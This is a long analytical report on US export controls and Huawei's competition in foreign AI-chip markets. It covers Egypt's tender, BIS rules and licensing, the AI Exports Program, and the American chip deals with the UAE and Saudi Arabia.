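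Common standards made the switch to Huawei easier in telecoms too. A phone works on any manufacturer's base station, so an operator could try Huawei in one province without its customers noticing. A buyer of Ascend chips also has to adopt Huawei's CANN software, which makes a first order riskier. Having adopted it, the buyer would be more likely to order from Huawei again.

The loans suit AI chips less well than they suited telephone networks. A mobile network can earn subscription fees for ten years or more, which the operator can use to repay its debt. A government cluster that runs a free assistant or a camera system earns nothing, and within about five years it will be slow compared with newer chips. Egypt could still be paying off a ten-year loan after replacing the hardware.

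The comparison could become more convincing if the shortage ends. Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later, according to 虎嗅网. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output in 2028 would equal about 1 million H100s, little more than it produces in 2026 with the help of its stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, the figure rises to 12 to 18 million, and Huawei could then sell in volume abroad. By then, the chips it has offered Egypt would be nearly due for replacement.

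## What can Washington do to keep Chinese AI chips out of other countries?

The US government cannot stop Huawei from shipping its own chips from China to Egypt, but it can limit how many chips Huawei makes, threaten people who use them abroad with penalties, and control how easily foreign buyers can get American chips instead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of these powers under export control law.

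| Instrument | Who has to comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking machines and AI memory | Suppliers to China, including foreign ones that rely on American technology | In force, with tighter rules for chip factories since November |
| Warning against using Chinese AI chips | Anyone in any country who uses, finances or services them | Issued in May 2025, with no known withdrawal |
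| Licences for American AI chips | Anyone shipping them to Egypt or some 40 other countries | In force, with five countries added in November |
| Limits on renting American chips to Chinese companies | Chip exporters and data centres everywhere | In force since 19 November |
| AI diffusion rule | Nobody, because Commerce never enforced it | Formally rescinded on 19 November |
| American AI Exports Program | Nobody, because joining is voluntary | 33 groups chosen, no export contract publicly known |

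### Limiting what Huawei can make

US export controls can apply to a factory in Taiwan or South Korea under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a product made abroad if its makers used certain American software or technology, or machines derived from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such machines, so its owner may need a US licence to supply a Chinese customer, even if nothing in the shipment comes from the United States.

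The Biden administration introduced its main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and expanded them a year later. The 2023 package closed loopholes and aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). A December 2024 rule added more foreign direct product rules and controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The rule also covered high-bandwidth memory, including the Korean products that Huawei can no longer buy.

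Huawei could also get processors by having someone else order them. In 2024, investigators found a processor made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside an Ascend chip, and TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese design company that had apparently placed the order. The next January the bureau issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories and companies that package chips to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the bureau trusts its designer or they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

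The bureau has few staff abroad, so enforcement depends mainly on companies checking their own customers. Most do, because a chip company can hardly stay in business without access to American technology. Washington also needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, which run their own export controls and whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment.

Trade diplomacy can weaken these controls too. In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through subsidiaries with different names. It suspended the change that November, during a trade truce with China. According to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027.

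The production controls probably do more than any other US measure to keep Chinese AI chips out of foreign markets, because they leave Huawei with too few chips to supply even its Chinese customers. But Washington cannot use them to block a particular sale, because Huawei decides who gets the chips it makes, and Egypt's order would take only about half a day's output.

### The warning to users

In May 2025 the bureau tried to deter Huawei's customers as well. It relied on General Prohibition 10, an existing rule similar to the law against handling stolen goods. Under the rule, nobody may buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item if they know that someone has broken US export law in connection with it.

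The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies this rule to Chinese AI chips by tracing how Huawei gets them made:

1. Huawei sends the design of an Ascend chip to a factory. The factory's machines or the design software derive from American technology, so this transfer probably needed a US licence, even if it took place entirely within China.
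2. The factory sends the finished chips back to Huawei, which probably needed a licence too.
3. Companies on the Entity List may have taken part, which would be a further reason to need one.

The bureau believes that at least one of these steps very probably required its permission. If the companies lacked that permission, the chips probably result from a violation, and anyone who knowingly uses them commits another. Possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of the right to receive American exports. A buyer can ask its supplier to confirm that the necessary licences exist, but Huawei seems very unlikely to be able to produce them. The only exemption is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do.

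The word "knowingly" would normally protect a foreign ministry that had no idea how a chip was made. But US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so the bureau could give the ministry that knowledge by publishing the guidance. Peter Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce official, traces this technique to the war in Ukraine in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). In 2022 the bureau began listing individual aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of US rules. Mechanics anywhere in the world then risked punishment for servicing a listed plane.

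The airliner precedent is less useful against Huawei. Airliners land at foreign airports and depend on parts and services from companies that fear US penalties, whereas an Ascend cluster stays in one building and gets its parts, software and engineers from Huawei, which is already on the Entity List.

The bureau soon dropped the words "anywhere in the world" from its first announcement (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*). The new wording is more diplomatic, but the guidance still notifies "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad", so foreign users face much the same legal risk as before.

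### Does the warning cover Egypt's chips?

The guidance names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It omits the 950 series, which Huawei announced later that year, but the bureau calls the list "not exhaustive". Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* also reads the warning as covering any Chinese AI chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090, the US control list's entry for such chips.

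The ratings given earlier are enough to check this. The US measure, total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A score of 4,800 puts a data-centre chip under control, and some smaller chips also qualify if they pack enough performance into a small area. The slower version of the 950DT reaches about 430 trillion operations at 16 bits, which gives

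430 × 16 = 6,880.

The faster version scores about 7,800. The 950DT is therefore covered unless Huawei had the necessary licences.

Egypt would gain little legal safety from choosing one type of chip over the other for its inference clusters. The bureau has named the 910B, so if Egypt took 600 of those, it could hardly argue that it had received no warning. The 950 series is not on the published list, but the general description would still cover it. In either case, the training cloud would contain 1,408 chips from the 950 series.

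The bureau is unlikely to prosecute officials of a friendly government, but it could more easily punish a bank that financed the purchase or a contractor that installed the racks. According to Lichtenbaum, US officials have told companies that they interpret the prohibition broadly. In their view, an exporter breaks it by supplying a part that someone else will put into a server with a Chinese AI chip, and a software company breaks it by sending an update that helps the chip work. He considers the legal basis for this unclear, since neither company handles the chip itself.

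A bank with business in both the United States and China also has to consider Beijing's response. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry threatened legal consequences for any organisation or person who helped carry out the US measures. A bank that withdrew from the Egyptian project because of the American warning might therefore have trouble in China.

No penalty against a foreign user of Ascend chips appears to be publicly known. This shows little about how strict the bureau would be, because it has had few users to punish; by Xu's account, Huawei has delivered very few chips abroad. If Egypt took the chips, the United States might prefer to pressure it quietly by refusing licences for the Nvidia chips that other Egyptian projects need, which would not require proving that anyone had broken the law.

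### Licences for American chips

The licence requirement for Egypt dates from November 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. The original controls had concentrated on China, so a Chinese buyer could try to get chips through another country. The bureau responded by extending the requirement to several existing groups of countries. Egypt, like most of the Middle East, is in a group the United States drew up because of concerns about missile technology. That classification is old and unrelated to Egypt's AI plans or its dealings with Huawei.

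A licence gives American officials influence because they can refuse it, delay it or attach conditions. They could, for example, require an Egyptian data centre to keep Nvidia chips away from Huawei's engineers. This influence depends on Egypt wanting American chips, and it is greater now that Egyptian companies have announced several projects likely to need them.

The same requirement makes American suppliers less attractive. When they bid for a government contract, they have to promise a delivery date without knowing when, or whether, they will receive permission. Huawei can promise delivery in 12 months and has only its own production to consider. The paperwork is much the same for 400 chips as for 40,000, so it is a heavier burden for small orders.

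Large buyers have negotiated better terms. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the United Arab Emirates to a more favoured country group, though only approved organisations there can get AI chips under the new terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). No comparable agreement with Egypt is publicly known.

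### The diffusion rule and its replacements

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace country-by-country decisions with a single global system. Its AI diffusion rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips everywhere, with exceptions that depended on the buyer and its country, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the administration wanted a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep the best technology from hostile states.

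The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have had almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had practically none, and most of the rest would have faced caps on their total imports. Adeli notes that Egypt was never going to be in the top tier.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Chipmakers and allied governments objected, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. One reason, according to The Next Web, was to avoid losing markets to Huawei.

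Withdrawing the rule may have made it harder for a small buyer like Egypt to get American chips. The Biden White House had said that orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would need no licence and would not count towards a country's ceiling. Huawei's offer is equivalent to about 900 of Nvidia's H100s, so a matching American order would probably have qualified. The withdrawal ended that exemption but left the 2023 licence requirement for Egypt in place.

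After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce the diffusion rule, some companies seem to have wondered whether other licence requirements still applied. In May 2026, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China still needs a licence for advanced chips, even if it receives them in another country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement is older than the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule never suspended it.

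The administration had promised to replace the earlier rule. It has since made bilateral agreements, started a scheme to promote exports and, in November 2026, issued a rule that formally rescinded the earlier one. The November rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China. Shipments to American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The exemption does not cover Egypt, so an American cloud company could find it easier to send chips to Malaysia than to Egypt.

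The other main part of the rule covers renting chips. US officials had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in a foreign data centre. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data-centre operators also need a licence if they later start serving such companies on that scale. Those that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

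The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Using the ratings given earlier, that is about 220 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 86 of its Rubins, which would fill little more than one rack. Huawei's offer to Egypt comes to about 15 million units.

The planned commercial data centres in Egypt could serve European and African customers freely, but serving a large Chinese customer would bring them under the licensing rule. Huawei could offer that customer Ascend chips instead, so the rule might create some foreign demand for its chips.

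According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is unusual for the bureau to credit a rule's text to others. This suggests that Commerce does not have sole control of chip policy, which makes it harder for a foreign buyer to know whose assurances to rely on.

### The American AI Exports Program

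The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, 2025). Commerce did not ask for proposals until April 2026. Groups of companies had until the end of June to offer complete packages, and they submitted 78 (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected. Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

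Commerce had planned to check each proposal within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days, so the last decisions should have come by about 20 September. It named the first 33 groups on 16 November. Nineteen companies lead the groups, and some lead more than one, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Microsoft, one of the companies the State Department had called about Egypt, is among the 19.

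The chosen groups go on a menu that American commercial diplomats will show to foreign buyers. They also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and priority referrals to government lenders. None of this guarantees a licence, a loan or a customer. The programme had produced no deals by August 2026, and no export contract under it was publicly known by early December. That is a poor result after more than a year, but most of the delay came from setting the programme up, and buyers have had the menu for less than three weeks.

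Commerce presumes that an export package is American enough if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from the United States. Suppliers of chips made in Taiwan may have trouble meeting this threshold, but they can ask for an exception. Chinese companies cannot take part, even as subcontractors or local partners, and a package cannot include an open-weight model that one of them developed. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's country can provide the main hardware or the AI model. Egypt could use this clause to request a package built around its own language model, Karnak.

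In its call for proposals, the International Trade Administration favoured markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a rival such as China, and where US support could affect the choice. Egypt's tender closely fits this description, but the programme had no suitable procedure for it in August, when groups applying had to offer everything from chips to applications without a particular customer in mind. Stan reports that a second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a specific deal, and they need to supply only the parts the buyer wants. That route would have been useful to the State Department three months earlier, when it started calling companies.

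### Who would pay?

The programme's website, *AI Consortia*, promises chosen groups "priority access to federal financing". The programme refers companies to agencies that apply their own rules, rather than lending money itself. The call for proposals lists loans, guarantees, equity investments, insurance and feasibility studies as possible forms of help.

Two agencies matter most for a country like Egypt. The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans from private banks. The US International Development Finance Corporation, an earlier investor in Cassava, finances projects in poorer countries. Both can spread the cost over many years, but they normally expect a return, and Egypt would still have to repay a loan.

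Grants would help more, but the programme does not offer them to buyers. Egypt cannot compare American finance with whatever a Chinese bank might offer until a US agency says how much it would provide.

### Would selling more chips keep Huawei out?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling American chips more freely. In May 2025 he called US export controls a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. He argues that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips and the machines to make them. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, similarly argued that if the United States turns other countries away, Huawei will supply them, and their engineers will learn its software. When a Malaysian official announced a project based on Huawei's Ascend chips, Sacks cited it as a reason to repeal the diffusion rule.

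Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but some evidence supports him. China has put more money into its chip industry since the controls began, and Huawei now makes processors that leading Chinese developers use. Early in 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that even "extremely aggressive" controls were unlikely to preserve an American lead of more than a year or two. Supporters of controls can reply that Huawei was already selling Ascend chips in 2019, three years before the main controls, so China would have pursued self-reliance anyway. A lead of a year or two also matters a great deal when models improve this quickly.

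The announcement Sacks cited showed that a government was interested in Huawei's chips, but not that Huawei could deliver them. Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any.

Those who want tighter controls mainly argue that Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace Nvidia abroad. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. He seems to have been right about the customers but too low on the quantity. Later estimates put Huawei's 2025 production at about 800,000, although some of the difference may come from stockpiled processors. Even so, Huawei's entire output for 2026 has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei could not have taken Nvidia's place in the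 Gulf states if Washington had refused to supply them.

Supporters of selling can answer that Huawei's shortage may end by about 2030, and that countries which started with CANN would then be ready to buy more. This is a reasonable argument for competing for early customers, but a weaker one for relaxing controls everywhere, since Huawei's output may barely grow before 2028.

Supporters of controls also argue that loose export rules help China directly. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The bureau would have had little reason to restrict remote access if Chinese companies had not been renting American chips abroad, which supports his claim. An advocate of sales could accept the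 new rule and still want faster licences for Egypt, since a data centre serving Egyptian ministries need not have any Chinese customers.

The sharper disagreement is about selling to China itself. Moolenaar says America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But in January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its review of licences to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments to China to half the number sold to American customers and bars them from taking factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued in 2025 that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

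US chip sales to China also affect how much Huawei can export. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200s, they need fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips, which leaves more for countries such as Egypt or Thailand. Under tight controls, Chinese companies will buy almost everything Huawei makes, which helps keep Ascend chips out of other countries for the next few years. But their money and engineers will also help Huawei improve, which could make it a stronger exporter later.

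Huawei's chip shortage protects American companies in the largest markets, where they need the least help, but Huawei can still fill an order as small as Egypt's, for 2,008 chips. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, and they want the administration to use it as a tool of foreign policy. Egypt's tender would be a good place to start, because American companies have shown little interest in such projects and the sums are small. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each, the roughly 415 B300s needed to match Huawei's offer at 16-bit precision would cost about $17 million, before servers, buildings and staff.

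## Why did the UAE and Saudi Arabia choose American chips?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but Huawei was offering only a few thousand. The US government could therefore set conditions, and the UAE's main AI company gave up Huawei equipment to meet them. Both countries have so far received far fewer American chips than they announced, and the number running is not publicly known.

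### G42 gives up Huawei

The Emirati company is G42, of Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. For several years G42 worked with both Chinese and American partners. It used Huawei hardware, ran trials of a Covid vaccine from the Chinese state company Sinopharm, and held shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, through an investment fund.

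American officials worried that China could get advanced chips through companies like G42, and in November 2023 the licence requirement for AI chips took effect for the UAE and Egypt. Within weeks G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) write in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that G42 had agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for this deal. The consultancy theCUBE Research writes in *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target*, its analysis of the Egyptian tender, that G42 removed its Huawei hardware and accepted conditions on personnel.

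Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would separate from China completely. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests that reported ties to Huawei may explain why the State Department remains cautious about sending chips to the UAE. Outsiders can't confirm whether the separation is complete, because nobody has published an inspection of G42's data centres. Still, the timing is good evidence that American pressure worked, since G42 announced the separation almost as soon as it needed licences for Nvidia's chips.

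### Large promises and smaller licences

When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, his administration was considering a deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the country. Hawkins and colleagues report that G42's share alone was about four times what the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have allowed it.

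The two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi during the visit. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners for about $30 billion. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The UAE had pledged in March to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure.

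Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched an AI company, Humain, the day before Trump's tour began there. Humain said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips. It also planned a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts with Elon Musk's xAI as the first customer, and AMD committed to supplying chips that could need a gigawatt of power by 2030, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*.

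The US was slow to grant export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes these approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy". G42's approval covered about a third of what it had hoped to buy in one year, and Humain's covered 6 per cent of the 600,000 chips it wanted. Even so, each approval allowed for about 84 times the computing power, at 16-bit precision, of Huawei's whole offer to Egypt.

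### What Country Group A:5 permits

Until July 2026, US export rules placed the UAE in D:4, the same missile-technology group as Egypt, and in a similar group for chemical and biological weapons. On 10 July, the Commerce Department removed the UAE from both groups and added it to A:5, whose other members are mostly long-standing American allies.

Some accounts make the change sound broader than it is. theCUBE Research, for example, writes that the UAE can now buy the best chips without individual licences. The official text, published as Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for AI chips and exempts a shipment only if the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list contains:

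- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Unlike G42 and Core42, the government agencies and the American companies can also receive some military, space and industrial goods with less paperwork. The Commerce Department promises to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but MGX still has to apply. Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide.

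G42 and Core42 will also have to apply if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. Just Security mentions a reported Emirati promise that American investors will own most of G42. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. Because the phrase is undefined, Washington can decide whether a company with American shareholders and an Emirati sheikh in charge qualifies, so it keeps considerable influence over G42 at least until April.

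The change is large for the listed companies because the exemption does not limit the number of chips. The department expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Just Security criticised the administration for giving up security conditions on earlier shipments without getting any visible concession on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. It also warned that limits on remote Chinese use of the data centres would end with the licences that contained them.

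The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has since addressed part of that problem. Buyers on the UAE list must still follow restrictions on how they use their chips. Morrison Foerster classifies the rental limits as one of those restrictions, so they presumably apply to G42 too. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said that countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences including a downgrade in export status.

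The UAE's treatment may also reflect its financial ties to Trump's family. Before the November 2025 approvals, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. MGX also used that venture's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule. The sequence does not prove that the UAE got the chips because of the investments. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) instead emphasizes the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Both could have mattered, and outsiders would find it hard to separate their effects.

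### Conditions and checks

The conditions on Gulf sales covered much more than Huawei. Under the plan of May 2025, American companies would have operated four-fifths of the UAE's new chips. theCUBE Research says US licences for sites that Microsoft runs in the UAE often restrict who may work there as well. Investment was another condition, at least informally. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales of November 2025 only after pressing the UAE to carry out its spending promises in the United States.

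The approvals also required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies have built compliance systems covering physical security, cybersecurity and the diversion of chips to other buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would monitor compliance continuously, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities. An inspector can check fairly easily whether chips are missing by counting them in their large racks. Finding out who is using them over a network is much harder, because a Chinese company could rent them through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, and the inspector would depend on the data centre's own customer records. No inspection results from either country are publicly known.

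Less is known about what Humain promised. The department's statement does not mention Huawei, and no text of a Saudi promise to avoid Huawei's equipment appears to be public. There may be a private one, since G42's agreement to divest was secret at first. Saudi Arabia has not received A:5 status, so Humain still needs licences, and Washington can therefore press it more directly than G42. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for terms like the UAE's.

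### Chips announced and chips running

The table uses the latest public information as of early December 2026.

| Project | Plan | Furthest step known |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 megawatts, with the first 200 due in 2026 | Under construction, with no confirmed start of service |
| G42's own Nvidia chips | 100,000 a year | A "first batch" of unknown size before July 2026 |
| Humain's Nvidia chips | 600,000 | Some in use since about December 2025, number unknown |
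| Humain's AMD chips | Up to 1,000 megawatts by 2030 | A first system running, size unknown |
| Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia | 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips | First installations planned for late 2026 |
| Humain and DataVolt campus on the Red Sea | 1,500 megawatts | Building work on the first 100 megawatts |

Stargate UAE was close to missing its first deadline. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected in 2026. Three weeks later, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a promotional newswire story, described them as "supposed to be live this year". No one appears to have announced their opening since.

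The firmest figure for the UAE dates from November 2025, when Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the country. The A100 came out in 2020, but 21,500 of them would still have about seven times the total rated 16-bit speed of the chips Huawei offered Egypt.

Government services in Saudi Arabia were reportedly using the first Nvidia chips by the summer of 2026. At the end of August, Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live* reported that a system of AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that Amazon's Saudi cloud project was also ready to launch before the end of the year.

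Humain's later plans are smaller and more specific than its first ones. In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, 50 of which would serve one unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the number of chips at 27,000. Humain has also started looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). By September, it and DataVolt had begun work on a data centre at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026).

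In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that $293 million of this is for about 25 megawatts of chips, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could later serve a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 million per megawatt, so 25 megawatts would cost about $750 million. The $293 million would cover about 40 per cent of that, and Humain presumably has to find the rest elsewhere. Even with Saudi state backing, the company is building in steps of tens of megawatts, far less than the totals it announced in 2025.

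### What China still sells in the Gulf

Both countries still use Chinese technology. Huawei supplies mobile network equipment to operators in both, and it opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. Lee cites a database that lists dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. In 2020 Huawei agreed with Saudi Arabia to develop AI for reading and processing Arabic. Alibaba Cloud works on smart-city projects in Saudi Arabia, and the search company Baidu signed partnerships on cloud services and self-driving research in both countries in 2023.

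Surveillance and city management account for much of this business. SenseTime, a facial recognition company from Hong Kong, worked with a Saudi partner on AI systems for Riyadh Season, an entertainment festival. The largest of these deals with a disclosed value is a $206 million SenseTime joint venture from 2022, worth less than 1 per cent of the planned cost of Stargate UAE. Many of the others have no public price, so some may be larger.

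American negotiators seem to have accepted this division in practice. They insisted that G42 remove Huawei from its AI systems, while Emirati phone companies kept using Huawei's networks. The Gulf states are also keeping some options that are neither American nor Chinese. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre for the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French maker of quantum computers.

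### Data centres in a war

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again that summer, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

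In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

The UAE is now rethinking the larger campus. Four of Reuters' sources said the 5-gigawatt project would probably become a network of data centres across the country rather than a single 26-square-kilometre site. Officials are considering air defences and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. The first gigawatt should still go ahead at the original site, with extra protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

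Even without another attack, the war makes Gulf data centres less profitable. The Just Security analysis draws on a model of data-centre costs that two of its writers had built. In that model, connecting a 100-megawatt centre took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and about two years in the United States. The two then assumed a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in non-computing construction costs, and annual war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment. Under these fairly cautious assumptions, returns in the UAE fell below those in the United States.

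Power may become another constraint. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Spreading the campus over several sites could make it safer from missiles, but each site would need its own grid connection and backup supply.

No Gulf government is known to have changed suppliers because of Iran's attacks, although the targets included American-owned sites in countries that host American forces, and a Chinese-run data centre might seem safer. Saudi Arabia has ordered more Nvidia chips since the attacks, and the UAE asked for and got easier access to them. So far, the war has affected where and how fast the two countries build data centres much more than whose chips they want.

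### Weighing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that American chips are better, and the Gulf companies' customers give them further reason to buy them. The companies plan to rent out much of their computing, and their largest tenants are American companies such as OpenAI and xAI, whose engineers already use Nvidia's chips and software. One American customer will take 60 per cent of Humain's new 84 megawatts of capacity, and it would be very unlikely to rent Huawei's Ascend chips, even at a large discount.

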